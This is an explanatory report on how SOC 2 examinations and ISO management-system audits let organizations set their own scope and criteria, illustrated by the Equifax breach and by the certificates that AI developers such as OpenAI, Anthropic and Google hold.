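# Certifying against organization-defined criteria: SOC 2, ISO management-system audits and frontier AI

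## What SOC 2 and ISO management-system audits are

SOC 2 examinations and ISO management-system audits are two common ways for an outside auditor to check how an organization runs itself. In a SOC 2 examination, a licensed accountant examines the measures a company takes to protect its customers' data and writes a report for those customers. The company usually provides a service such as cloud storage or payroll. In an ISO audit, a specialist firm called a certification body examines an organization's management system, meaning the policies, roles and review cycles it uses to pursue its objectives in an area such as quality or information security. If the system meets the relevant International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard, the firm issues a certificate.

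In both SOC 2 and ISO management-system audits, the audited organization helps set the criteria it is judged against. It chooses which of its products and sites the auditor examines, and it has a large say in how much protection is enough. An Illinois law will bring a similar arrangement to AI. From 2028, developers of the most capable models must undergo audits under a section of the law that binds them to safety frameworks they write themselves.

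### The three parties

An audit of this kind involves the audited organization, the auditor, and a reader who relies on the result. The reader is typically a customer that cannot observe its supplier's internal operations.

A company can sometimes check a supplier's work against its own records. The Journal of Accountancy's *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011) describes a company that pays another firm to mail out its sales literature. The company can find errors in the firm's figures by comparing them with its own printing and postage costs. The same article describes a health care provider that sends patient data to an outside firm for analysis. The provider remains responsible for the privacy promises it made to its patients, but its own books would not show if the analysts were careless with the data. It has to rely on the supplier's controls, which are specific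 measures such as a quarterly review of who has access to patient files.

The provider could ask a supplier about its controls. Suppliers hand out lists of controls and answers to frequently asked questions, but the Journal of Accountancy points out that in 2011 they had no common criteria for describing their systems or judging whether the controls were effective. The provider could also send its own inspectors, but that is expensive, and if every customer did the same, a supplier with a thousand customers would be inspected a thousand times. A single independent audit serves all of those customers.

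The vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 17000 (ISO/IEC, 2020) defines terms for these options. (The IEC is the International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes some standards jointly with ISO.) An organization that checks itself performs a first-party assessment, and a customer that checks its supplier performs a second-party one. A third-party assessment comes from someone independent of the supplier who has no interest as a user.

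### Attestation and certification

SOC 2 is a form of attestation, which to accountants means a formal opinion on someone else's statement. The company's management writes a description of its system and signs an assertion that the description is accurate and that the controls in it were suitably designed. The accountant gathers evidence and gives an opinion on both points. A Type 1 report covers only these two points, as of a single date. For a Type 2 report, management also asserts that the controls operated effectively over a period, and the accountant tests that claim and lists each test with its result. Customers can therefore see which controls failed and decide whether the failures matter to their own business.

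According to the *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*, use of a SOC 2 report is restricted to the company and parties who understand its system, the risks to that system and how controls address those risks. For the general public, a company can commission a SOC 3 report, which contains an opinion but no detailed test results.

ISO defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO writes the standards but does not certify anyone. Certification bodies do the auditing, and accreditation bodies formally recognize that a certifier is competent. The British certifier BSI, for example, holds accreditation for its AI audits from three such bodies, most recently ANAB in the United States. Accreditation is optional, and ISO advises buyers that a certifier without it may still be reputable.

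Many companies advertise themselves as "SOC 2 certified". No such status exists, as the accountant DeKock (2024), in *How Do I Communicate My New SOC 2 Report?*, explains, and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which created SOC 2, tells companies not to use the phrase. Amy Pawlicki, a vice president of the AICPA, gives the reason in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*. One examination may cover security alone and another may cover four further subjects, so a uniform badge would suggest that every company had done the same things. A report can also contain an unfavorable opinion, so having one proves little until somebody reads it. (Pawlicki's more pressing worry is boilerplate reports signed by accountants who performed no examination.)

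SOC 2 attestation and ISO certification are less distinct than accountants suggest. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, "attestation" means any statement that an organization has met stated requirements, and "certification" means attestation by a third party. A favorable SOC 2 opinion comes close to fitting that definition of certification. For a reader, the main difference is how much each document discloses. An ISO certificate states a conclusion and a scope, whereas a SOC 2 report describes the system, the organization's promises, its controls and, in a Type 2 report, the tests of those controls.

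### How the schemes arose

SOC 2 grew out of financial auditing. When a company outsources its payroll, its own auditors need some assurance about the payroll firm's figures, and accountants used to provide it under an AICPA standard known as SAS 70. Customers then began asking for SAS 70 reports on matters that had little to do with financial statements, such as privacy. In 2011 the AICPA split the work between SOC 1 reports, which cover controls that bear on customers' financial reporting, and SOC 2 reports, which cover the rest. By early 2026, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, SOC examinations were among the most popular of their type, and accounting firms had built large practices around them.

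ISO's first management-system standards covered quality. ISO 9001 sets requirements for a quality management system in any kind of organization, and it remains by far the most widely used standard in the family. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) counts 1,474,118 ISO 9001 certificates, against 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001, which applies the same approach to information security. ISO launched a new edition of ISO 9001 on September 16, 2026 (ISO, 2026), and certified organizations must now move to it from the 2015 edition.

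ISO/IEC 42001 extends the approach to organizations that develop or use AI. ISO's *Shaping the future through standards* calls it the first global standard on AI management systems. In July 2025, ISO added a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify organizations against ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2025). The management-system standards share a common structure and much identical wording, so an organization certified against one can build on the same system to get certified against another. For the same reason, ISO/IEC 27001, the best known of the security standards, is a fair guide to how the AI standard works.

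### What the organization defines for itself

The AICPA sets the requirements for SOC 2 in its *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020), whose title names the five categories that an examination can cover. According to Colby's *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* (2023), a 2022 revision updated the explanatory notes but did not change the criteria.

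But many of these criteria end with the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives", so what they require depends largely on what those objectives are. Criterion CC6.4, for instance, requires a company to restrict physical access to data centers and other sensitive places to authorized personnel, to meet its objectives. In a SOC 2 examination, the objectives are the company's commitments to its customers and its "system requirements", meaning how the system must function for the company to honor those commitments and comply with relevant laws or industry guidelines. The commitments are whatever management has declared in contracts, service-level agreements or public statements such as a privacy notice.

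The effect is clearest in the availability category, whose objective, according to the AICPA, "does not, in itself, set a minimum acceptable performance level". A hosting company that promises to be online 99.99% of the time and one that promises 95% can both receive a favorable opinion if each has controls good enough for its own promise. A customer who knows only that both "have SOC 2" cannot tell how much uptime each one promises.

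The company also chooses its controls. Sikich's *How TSC Trust Services Criteria can improve your business* says SOC 2 "does not establish a standard set of controls". The criteria come with "points of focus", which are suggestions about what a good control might cover, but the auditor need not assess whether the company has addressed each one.

This freedom has limits. A company that picks a category must normally address every criterion in it. It must also write its system description to the AICPA's criteria and disclose its principal commitments there. Plante Moran's *AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports* (2019) identified this disclosure requirement as new. The auditor does not have to take the commitments as given, either. The table of contents of the AICPA's SOC 2 guide, reproduced by World of Books, lists a section on assessing whether the stated commitments are appropriate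 among the conditions for accepting the job.

ISO/IEC 27001 divides the work differently. ISO/IEC (2022), in the standard's current edition, allows no organization to claim conformity if it has left out any requirement in Clauses 4 to 10, which make up the body of the text. But many of those clauses require the organization to decide something. It must:

- determine the boundaries of its management system (Clause 4.3);
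- set its own "risk acceptance criteria", the level of risk it is prepared to live with (6.1.2);
- determine which controls it needs to treat the risks it has found, designing them itself or taking them from any source (6.1.3);
- compare its choice with a reference list in Annex A of the standard, to make sure it has overlooked nothing necessary.

The organization records the outcome in a Statement of Applicability, where it lists the controls it considers necessary, states whether each is in place, and justifies excluding any control in Annex A. Risk owners, whom the organization also identifies, then approve the plan and accept the remaining risk. According to the standard's introduction, others can use the standard to assess whether an organization can meet "the organization's own information security requirements".

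The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, by contrast, is a fixed checklist for businesses that handle card payments. It defines which systems are in scope and requires outside vulnerability scans at least every three months and, generally, passwords of at least twelve characters. A business cannot choose eight characters because it is willing to accept more risk. Recent versions let a company meet many of the requirements by its own method if an assessor finds that the method achieves the stated objective, but the standard still sets that objective.

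| | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 27001 | Payment-card standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the general requirements | AICPA | ISO and the IEC | A council founded by the card companies |
| What the audit covers | Services and categories that the company selects | Boundaries that the organization sets | Systems that handle card data or could affect its security |
| How much protection is enough | Enough to meet the company's commitments and system requirements | Enough to meet the organization's risk acceptance criteria | What the standard specifies |
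| Which controls | The company's choice | The organization's choice, compared with Annex A | Mostly those in the standard |

SOC 2 and ISO management-system standards leave much to the organization for good reasons. A payroll processor and a dating site face different threats, so a single list of controls would be too much for one and too little for the other. Such a list would also become outdated. However, two organizations can pass the same kind of audit with very different levels of protection, and the audited organization helps set the criteria even though it has the most to gain from easy ones.

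### Adherence and adequacy

Suppose a public swimming pool has a written plan under which an attendant tests the chlorine every Monday. An inspector finds fifty-two logbook entries for fifty-two Mondays and watches the attendant do a test. The inspector has checked adherence, which is whether the pool does what its plan says, and found that it does. Adequacy is whether the plan, if followed, would keep the risk acceptably low. Here, that means whether a weekly test keeps swimmers from falling ill, even in August with four hundred children a day in the water. The inspector can't determine this from the logbook. They would need to know something about chlorine and bacteria, and somebody would have to say how much illness is acceptable.

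SOC 2 and ISO audits check adequacy as well as adherence. The SOC 2 opinion that controls "operated effectively" is mostly about adherence, while the opinion that they were "suitably designed" concerns whether they were adequate to meet the organization's promises. If a pool's operator has promised customers water that is safe to swim in, the auditor has to ask whether weekly testing can deliver that. If the operator has promised only to test the water regularly, weekly testing is enough, though the auditor may object that such a weak promise is inappropriate.

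ISO/IEC 27001 requires an organization's own top management to review the management system at planned intervals for its "continuing suitability, adequacy and effectiveness". The certifier can check that the review took place and that management considered the required inputs, but management judges adequacy against a level of risk that the organization chose.

ISO/IEC 17000, the field's official vocabulary, has a similar pair of terms for checking claims. "Verification" confirms that a claim about past events or results is truthful, and "validation" confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. The weaker requirement for validation is appropriate because it is harder to get evidence that a plan will work than evidence that somebody followed it.

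### The steps of an audit

The two schemes differ in paperwork but follow much the same course.

1. **Scope.** Management decides which services, sites and teams the audit will cover and, for a SOC 2 Type 2 report, over what period. It also decides how to treat subcontractors.
2. **Criteria and controls.** Management states its commitments or risk limits, assesses its risks and selects controls. The result is a system description in SOC 2 and a Statement of Applicability in ISO/IEC 27001.
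3. **Testing.** The SOC 2 auditor examines the design of the controls and, for Type 2, tests their operation. ISO certifiers work in two stages, which KPMG (2026) sets out for the AI standard: first the documents, then the implementation.
4. **Reporting.** SOC 2 reports typically appear 30 to 45 days after the period ends, according to KPMG's *SOC2* (2025), and customers generally expect a new one every year. An ISO certifier that is satisfied issues a certificate and returns for shorter surveillance audits in the following two years.
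5. **Payment and supervision of the auditor.** The audited organization normally hires and pays the auditor. Other accountants review the work of SOC 2 auditors, and accreditation bodies oversee the certifiers that have sought accreditation.

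## Drawing the scope

KPMG explains that in a SOC 2 examination, management makes several scoping decisions before it engages the accountant. In an ISO audit, the organization answers most of the same questions in a single scope statement. Scoping mistakes are hard to correct later because the auditor does not test anything outside the scope. A customer who sees only a logo on a website cannot tell what the scope covers.

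### Scoping a SOC 2 examination

In SOC 2, a system consists of the infrastructure, software, people, procedures and data that a company uses to deliver a service. A company with six products can put all six into one description, or only the two whose customers have asked for a report. It has less freedom to leave out parts of a product it includes. If engineers release new code through a build server, that server is part of how the company delivers the service, and the accountant should object if the description omits it.

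Management then picks from the five categories. Security is the usual minimum because its criteria, known as the common criteria, also apply to the other four. Availability is about whether customers can use the system when the company promised they could. Processing integrity is about whether the system processes data completely, accurately and on time. Confidentiality covers information the company has agreed to protect, such as a client's trade secrets, and privacy covers personal information. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Illustrative Type 2 SOC 2® Report* (2023) covers only security and availability. If a payroll company made the same selection, its accountant would test whether outsiders could get into the system, but not whether the system paid people the right amounts.

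A Type 2 report also needs a period, commonly three to twelve months. A short period lets a company give customers its first report sooner, but it gives the accountant less to test. An examination of April to June provides no evidence of how a control worked over the December holidays, and it may miss a yearly exercise such as restoring the system from backups. Readers should also check for gaps between reports. According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, the company's last two reports cover January to June 2025 and July 2025 to June 2026, with no gap between them. Some time after a report's period ends, a company may offer customers a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed since then. Management writes this letter, and the accountant does not examine it.

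Most online services run on other companies' computers, so the treatment of subcontractors matters a good deal. Under the carve-out method, the company names the subcontractor, describes what it does and lists the controls it expects the subcontractor to have, but the accountant does not test those controls. Under the inclusive method, the company includes the subcontractor's controls in its description, and the accountant tests them along with the company's own. The *Subject Index* of the AICPA's 2018 SOC 2 guide lists the choice between the two methods among management's responsibilities.

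The inclusive method gives the reader more evidence, but it requires the subcontractor's cooperation. The subcontractor's managers have to provide their own assertion, and the accountant has to be independent of both firms. A hosting provider with thousands of customers is unlikely to do this for each of them. It normally commissions its own SOC 2 report and expects customers to rely on that.

Carving out a provider of this kind is therefore often sensible. The company must still supervise the provider, because the common criteria require it to manage the risks from its suppliers, and the accountant tests whether it does. But a reader who wants to assess the whole service also has to get the provider's report, check that it covers the same services and months, and see which subcontractors the provider has carved out.

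Customers are responsible for some controls. For example, when an employee leaves, the customer has to tell the supplier so that it can close the employee's account. SOC reports list such tasks as complementary user entity controls ("user entity" means customer), and the supplier's claims depend on them. In a SOC 1 report, Google (2024) asserts that its controls achieved their objectives, provided that customers carried out theirs throughout the period.

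A SOC 2 report lists the controls that the supplier expects its customers to operate, but the accountant does not check whether customers operate them. A customer that files the report without reading the list may have a security gap that nobody has examined. A very long list is also a warning sign, because the supplier may have left customers work it could have done itself.

### The ISO scope statement

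Under Clause 4.3 of ISO/IEC 27001, an organization setting the boundaries of its management system must consider its own circumstances, the requirements of interested parties such as customers and regulators, and how its activities depend on those of other organizations. It must document the resulting scope. If it outsources a process that matters to the management system, it must control that process, and the certifier examines how it does so. Unlike SOC 2, the standard has no categories to choose from and no carve-out method.

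The certificate includes a short version of the scope. For example, EY CertifyPoint (2026), a Dutch certification body in the Ernst & Young group, issued an ISO 9001 certificate to Google. The front page shows the name Google LLC and an asterisk. The back limits the scope to "the software development, deployment, and customer support processes for Enterprise Customers" in two product areas, Google Cloud Platform and Google Workspace. Two further documents list the individual products and locations, and a Google manual defines the limits of the management system itself.

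An information security certificate also depends on a particular version of the Statement of Applicability. For Google's advertising business, EY CertifyPoint (2025) cites the version dated January 3, 2025. Knowing exactly what the certifier examined requires all of these documents, but most customers see no more than the front page.

### Narrow and wide scopes

A company can have legitimate reasons to keep the scope narrow. Every product, office and team costs money to audit, and ISO certifiers base an audit's length largely on the number of people in scope. A customer who buys one product gains little from test results about another. A company that has just bought a competitor may need a year to bring the new staff under its own rules, and leaving them out and disclosing this is more honest than describing controls they do not yet follow. A clear boundary also helps the auditor know whose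 accounts and which servers to check.

Scope is harder to draw when the parts inside the boundary depend on parts outside it, or hold the same data. Pellworth, an invented company, stores contracts for law firms. It also sells a newer search tool, which keeps its own copy of the contracts. Pellworth rents its servers from a large hosting provider and pays an outside call center whose staff can reset customers' passwords. Its managers are considering two scopes for a Type 2 report.

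| | Narrow scope | Wide scope |
|---|---|---|
| System | Storage service | Storage service and search tool |
| Categories | Security | Security, availability and confidentiality |
| Period | April to June | Twelve months |
| Call center | Carved out | Included |
| Hosting provider | Carved out | Carved out |

Either examination could end in a favorable opinion, after which Pellworth could put the same SOC logo on its website. Under the narrow scope, the accountant tests who can get into the storage service but not who can get into the search tool, although both give access to the same contracts. The accountant checks that Pellworth supervises the call center, perhaps by reading its monthly reports, but not whether the staff there verify a caller's identity before resetting a password. Because the scope leaves out availability, the accountant need not check whether Pellworth could restore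 the contracts after a fire. The examination also covers only three months of the year.

The wide scope closes those gaps but leaves others. The accountant still does not test the hosting provider's data centers. Without the processing integrity category, nobody tests whether a search for termination clauses finds every contract that has one, and a lawyer may care about that more than anything in the report. The law firms also still have their own duties, such as telling Pellworth when a lawyer leaves.

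Pellworth would face a similar choice in wording an ISO scope statement. "Operation of the document storage service" leaves out the search tool and the engineers who write the code, although it sounds much like "development, operation and support of all products", which covers both.

### Equifax's certificates

The American credit bureau Equifax held security certifications in 2017, when attackers accessed the personal information of more than 143 million people. The most detailed account of what those certifications covered is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Investigation into Equifax Inc. and Equifax Canada Co.’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2019). PIPEDA is Canada's privacy law for businesses.

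The attackers got in on May 13, 2017, through an online Equifax portal where Americans dispute errors in their credit files. The portal ran on Apache Struts, a software platform with a publicly known flaw. Equifax had received notice of the flaw and its patch on March 8 and had sent out an internal alert, but employees failed to patch the portal. The company's only scanning tool missed the flaw because it did not check the right directory. For about 77 days the attackers moved around undetected and reached several hundred database tables. Equifax had set the firewalls between the portal and the databases, which the investigators called "glass walls", to let a broad range of queries through.

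The stolen data included the payment card details of Canadians who had bought certain products or fraud alerts by phone. Equifax kept those details in a database that it had left out of its annual certification against the payment card standard, although industry rules require that certification to cover every system that handles card data. So a company can draw the boundary in the wrong place even when the rules specify where it must go. An assessor who examined the database would have had to ask which other systems could reach it, and the open firewalls were part of the answer. It is unclear whether the assessor would have found them, or whether Equifax would have fixed them in time. The forensic firm that Equifax hired after the breach found that the company did not meet the standard.

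Equifax's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covered all of the company's sites, in more than 13 countries, so the failure to patch the portal appears to have been within its scope. EY CertifyPoint had audited and certified the company's processes for updating software, according to BIIA's *Equifax reported that its customer-required ISO certification from EY CertifyPoint was suspended*, a summary of a MarketWatch story.

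But EY CertifyPoint audited only a sample of the sites. The Toronto headquarters, where most of Equifax Canada's security staff worked, had not been in the sample since at least 2014. A Canadian customer who learned that the certificate covered Toronto could reasonably have assumed that an auditor had been there. A wider scope is therefore not always better. If the auditor spreads the same number of days over more sites, each site gets less attention, and the certificate does not show which sites the auditor skipped.

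Equifax Canada had relied on the certificate as evidence that its American parent was protecting Canadians' data. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada accepted that this is generally reasonable if the certificate is current, the auditor and the standard are suitable, and nothing else suggests a problem. But Equifax Canada had seen reports from outside penetration testers, who found in December 2015 that the network did not meet its security objectives and a year later that the situation was still inadequate. The regulator concluded that the company should not have relied on the certificate when it had evidence that contradicted it.

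### What AI developers' certificates cover

AI developers hold the same kinds of certificates and reports, and mostly present them as assurance for business customers. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists eight enterprise products as of July 28, 2026. They include ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding assistant Codex and the API that other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own software, but not the consumer versions of ChatGPT. Six of the eight are in scope for SOC 2 Type 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and the privacy standard ISO/IEC 27701. The other two, ChatGPT Business and the newer OpenAI Presence, are in scope for two of the three.

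When OpenAI announced its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, it gave the scope as "OpenAI’s API, ChatGPT Enterprise, and ChatGPT Edu services". Its 2026 SOC 2 report covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy, but not processing integrity, the category closest to the question of whether a model's answers are correct. Neither of OpenAI's two compliance pages lists a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems.

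Anthropic (2025) announced that the accredited certifier Schellman had certified its AI management system, which includes processes to ensure that AI systems "are designed, developed, and deployed in an ethical, secure and accountable manner". Development would naturally include training, but the official scope is the one on the certificate, which Anthropic keeps in its online Trust Center. The public registry entry, the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), names the standard but gives no scope. Anthropic also wrote that the certification builds on its existing work, including its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for catastrophic risks. The announcement does not indicate that Schellman checked whether Anthropic follows that policy.

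On its support site, Anthropic presents its SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates as credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API, and covers consumer products on a separate page. *TX RAMP Level 2 Certification Claude* (2026), a document from a Texas program that vets cloud services for state agencies, describes the SOC 2 audit as an assessment of the "production environment" that hosts these commercial services. It adds that Anthropic does not by default train models on API customers' inputs or outputs. An auditor could test that promise about training data without examining how Anthropic trains its models or what they can do.

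Google's ISO/IEC 42001 certification covers Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app, according to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*. To check a particular service, buyers need Google Cloud's product-by-product audit table, where Gemini in BigQuery has a tick in four columns and Gemini in Firebase has a tick in three. Amazon's certification against the same standard was narrower when AWS, its cloud business, announced it in 2024. It covered four services, including Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from several developers. In November 2025 AWS reported a surveillance audit with no findings, a result that applies to how it manages the services in scope and not to the rest of Amazon's AI.

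Companies sometimes claim more for a certificate than the certifier does. When Google (2024) announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification, it wrote that this "certifies that Gemini has been developed, deployed, and maintained responsibly". EY CertifyPoint warns in the small print of Google's ISO 9001 certificate that sample-based assessments have inherent limitations and that the certificate gives no assurance about the organization's performance. The two certificates are for different standards, but both standards concern management systems. An auditor can find that Google has a sound system for managing AI without establishing that it built Gemini responsibly.

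None of these published descriptions mentions training runs, the use of models inside the company, or catastrophic risk. For SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001, this is because developers define the scope by listing products, and an unreleased model is not yet part of any product, even if hundreds of the developer's engineers are using it.

The audits may still provide some evidence about catastrophic risk. To serve customers, a developer has to keep a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, in its production environment. The controls that keep intruders away from customer data there probably help protect the weights too. The audits provide much less evidence about copies that researchers keep on other computers. None of the five SOC 2 categories covers what a paying customer might do with a model, such as getting help to make a biological weapon.

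The ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are harder to judge from outside. If the scope includes the development of AI systems, it could extend to training and internal use, and the audit could touch on catastrophic risk if the developer's own risk assessment does. To find out, a buyer or regulator should ask for the full scope statement and the Statement of Applicability, and check whether they cover the computers on which the developer trains its models and the staff who use those models before release.

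## Setting the criteria and choosing the controls

Once management has settled the scope, the auditor needs criteria for assessing what falls within it. Accountants may use only "suitable" criteria, so a client cannot hire an accountant to confirm that its security is "world-class", but suitable criteria can still require very little.

### The tests for suitable criteria

The AICPA lists four attributes of suitable criteria: relevance, objectivity, measurability and completeness. ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work other than financial audits and reviews, lists five. The lists overlap because the AICPA based its current attestation standards on ISAE 3000, as the Journal of Accountancy reported when the AICPA standards came out.

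| AICPA | ISAE 3000 | Meaning | A criterion that would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Relevance | It bears on the subject and helps readers decide | For data security: "The company has modern offices" |
| Objectivity | Neutrality | It is free from bias | "Only breaches that management considers serious count" |
| Measurability | Reliability | Different auditors would get reasonably consistent results | "Security is world-class" |
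| Completeness | Completeness | It omits nothing likely to affect readers' decisions | Rules on employees' accounts that ignore contractors |
| No separate test | Understandability | Readers can understand the result | A score on a scale that the company does not explain |

The AICPA also requires that readers have access to the criteria. An opinion that a company meets "Internal Policy 14" is useless to a customer who cannot read that policy.

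An accountant rarely has to apply these tests personally. The Journal of Accountancy explained the logic in 2001, under an earlier version of the standards. Criteria are ordinarily suitable if a group of experts set them through due process, for example by publishing a draft for comment. The accountant has to check any other criteria for the four attributes, and should decline the job if the criteria lack them. The Trust Services Criteria count as suitable by definition because an AICPA committee with that standing issues them.

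That covers the published text, but each company fills in the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives" with its own commitments, which the accountant has to judge case by case. In a SOC 1 examination, the accountant must determine whether management's stated control objectives are reasonable in the circumstances, and the SOC 2 guide includes a similar check on commitments.

None of the tests directly concerns strictness. A rule that nobody may drive faster than 150 miles an hour past a school is relevant, unbiased and easy to measure. Completeness comes closest, since parents would certainly want to know about other dangers on the road, but it is a test for missing factors and the rule's problem is a bad number. An accountant who thinks a client's criteria are too lenient therefore has to argue that they are unreasonable or would mislead readers, which is a harder conversation than pointing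 to a missing item. (The same difficulty arises when an AI developer writes its own safety framework.)

The AICPA has proposed replacing the section of its standards that contains the four tests, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Public Comment on Proposed Updates to Attestation Standards*. Anyone designing a new audit scheme should check the final wording.

### From criterion to control in SOC 2

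The security category has 33 criteria. Seventeen come from a general framework for internal control by COSO, a committee of American accounting and finance associations, and cover matters such as ethics and the board of directors. The other 16 are closer to what most people would call security, such as controlling access to systems, detecting intruders and managing changes to software.

Criterion CC6.2 requires the company to register and authorize each person before giving them a login, and to remove the login "when user access is no longer authorized". It has three points of focus: the owner of the system or data should authorize each login, the company should have a process for removing logins that people no longer need, and somebody should periodically review who has logins.

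Management may adapt these suggestions or consider other characteristics instead. According to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, under the AICPA's guide the company and its auditor determine whether the controls materially meet the criterion. For instance, a company could skip the periodic review if its software closed accounts so reliably that a review would add nothing.

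Management then writes the controls. Pellworth, the invented company that stores contracts for law firms, could meet CC6.2 in either of these ways:

| | Strong control | Weak control |
|---|---|---|
| New accounts | The owner of the contract database approves each request | Any manager approves the request |
| People who leave | The personnel system closes the account within one hour | The manager emails the help desk, which closes the account within ten working days |
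| Review | A nightly check compares open accounts with the payroll | The IT manager reads through the list of accounts once a year |

If sixty people leave Pellworth in a year, their accounts stay open for at most 60 hours in total, or two and a half days, under the strong control. Under the weak one, the total could reach 840 days, since ten working days are usually fourteen calendar days. One of those people may be angry and know which contracts a rival would pay for, and could use a still-open account to copy them.

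Both versions could pass, because CC6.2 sets no deadline. Whether the weak one should pass depends on what Pellworth has promised. If its contracts guarantee that only current staff can open a law firm's files, an accountant should conclude that a control that allows a ten-day delay is badly designed. If Pellworth has promised only "commercially reasonable safeguards", the accountant has much less basis for a judgment. Two competent accountants might then disagree, which is a weakness in a criterion that is supposed to allow reasonably consistent measurement.

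The wording of a control also affects which exceptions the report lists. Suppose Pellworth adopts the strong control and one account stays open for three hours. The control did not work as described, so if the accountant tests that case, the report lists an exception. Under the weak control, an account that stays open for nine days is not an exception. A customer who skims the two reports for exceptions will prefer the company that leaves accounts open longer. Managers and their consultants know this, so they have a reason to write loose deadlines even when the staff usually act faster.

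### Risk acceptance and the Statement of Applicability

An ISO/IEC 27001 audit reaches the same accounts through the organization's risk assessment. The organization first decides how it will rate risks and what level of risk it will accept. It then identifies how information within the scope could lose its confidentiality, integrity or availability, and names an owner for each risk. Finally, it estimates each risk's consequences and realistic likelihood, and compares the result with the level it will accept.

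The standard does not prescribe a scale. Many organizations rate likelihood and consequence from 1 to 5 and multiply them. Pellworth might rate the risk that a former employee reads clients' contracts at 3 for likelihood and 4 for consequence, for a score of 12. If it has decided to accept scores of up to 8, it has to act, for example by closing accounts automatically, which might reduce the likelihood to 1 and the score to 4. If it accepts scores of up to 12, it can keep the ten-day delay.

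Pellworth then compares its controls with the 93 listed in Annex A. One of these requires the organization to grant, review, change and remove access rights in accordance with its own access policy. Whether Pellworth accepts 8 or 12, it would mark this control as applicable and in place in the Statement of Applicability, because it would have a policy and follow it in either case. The difference between one hour and ten days appears in the policy, which customers normally do not see.

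The controls that a Statement of Applicability excludes are more useful to look at than the ones it includes. A firm that writes no software can reasonably leave out the control on secure coding. If Pellworth left it out, the certifier should ask who wrote the search tool. A reader who obtains the document can ask similar questions without knowing much about security.

The certifier can also raise a nonconformity if Pellworth left a system within the scope out of its risk assessment, if it excluded a control that it needs to bring a risk below its own limit, or if two departments scored the same risk at 4 and at 20. The standard requires an organization's repeated assessments to give "consistent, valid and comparable results", but they need not be comparable with another organization's, so a score of 12 may mean something entirely different at another company.

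A certifier would find it much harder to object to the limit itself, because the standard gives no figure to cite in choosing between a limit of 8 and one of 12. But if Pellworth accepted every risk up to 25, the top of its scale, its risk assessment would be a formality, and a competent auditor would ask top management to explain that.

### The equivalent steps for AI

ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same sequence to AI risks, starting with a policy that the organization writes and ending with a Statement of Applicability. Its reference list has 38 controls, covering areas such as training data quality, information for users and incident reporting. Most of them require the organization to have a process but let it decide what the process contains. The control on testing, for example, requires the organization to define and document how it will verify and validate an AI system and to specify criteria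 for doing so. A developer that releases a medical chatbot only if it answers 99% of test questions safely meets this requirement, and one that sets the threshold at 80% appears to meet it too, provided that it documented the figure and its risk assessment supports it.

ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an AI system impact assessment, which ISO/IEC 27001 does not. The organization must assess how its development, provision or use of AI systems could affect individuals, groups and societies, document the result, and consider it in the risk assessment. An employer that wants to screen job applications with AI, for example, would have to assess whether the system might unfairly reject older applicants, even if the employer faced no risk of a lawsuit.

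### Whose risk the organization manages

Pellworth's consequence score of 4 depends on whose loss it counts. If a former employee leaked a law firm's file on a planned takeover, the firm's client might lose $50 million when the deal collapsed. Pellworth might lose one customer that pays it $40,000 a year, plus whatever a court awards, which its customer agreements probably cap. The consequence is a 5 if Pellworth scores the harm to the client, but it could be a 2 if Pellworth scores the harm to itself. The risk would then fall from 15 to 6 without the contracts being any more secure.

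ISO's general guidance on risk management defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and in a management system those objectives are the organization's own. ISO/IEC 27001 also requires the organization to decide which needs of interested parties, including outside ones, it will address through the management system. This protects a bank that can negotiate strict terms with a supplier, but it does less for the people named in the bank's files, who have no contract with the supplier and may never learn that it exists.

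The impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organization to consider harm to outsiders. This is an improvement, but the organization still decides how much weight to give that harm. Management could document that its hiring tool rejects qualified older applicants slightly more often, consider the finding, and accept the remaining risk. The applicants take no part in that decision. The certifier can check that management considered the assessment, and would have stronger grounds to object if the tool broke a discrimination law or the company's own AI policy.

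The same issue came up in Europe over the EU AI Act, which sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems such as those used in hiring and credit. The Act relies on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Adopting ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged would have been the quick solution.

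The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, concluded that the existing international standards were useful but insufficient. According to its *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, while the ISO standards on AI management consider risk in terms of the organization and its objectives. The Act also regulates individual AI systems as products, so a well-run organization can still have a system that fails to meet the requirements. The Joint Research Centre also wanted requirements precise enough to verify, whereas many existing standards offer flexible guidance.

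The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC drafted their own standard, prEN 18286, and released it for comment in October 2025. It sets out a quality management system for providers of high-risk AI, organized around the EU AI Act's requirements and the risks to people that the Act names. A provider following the standard cannot drop a legal requirement even if its own risk assessment finds the risk tolerable.

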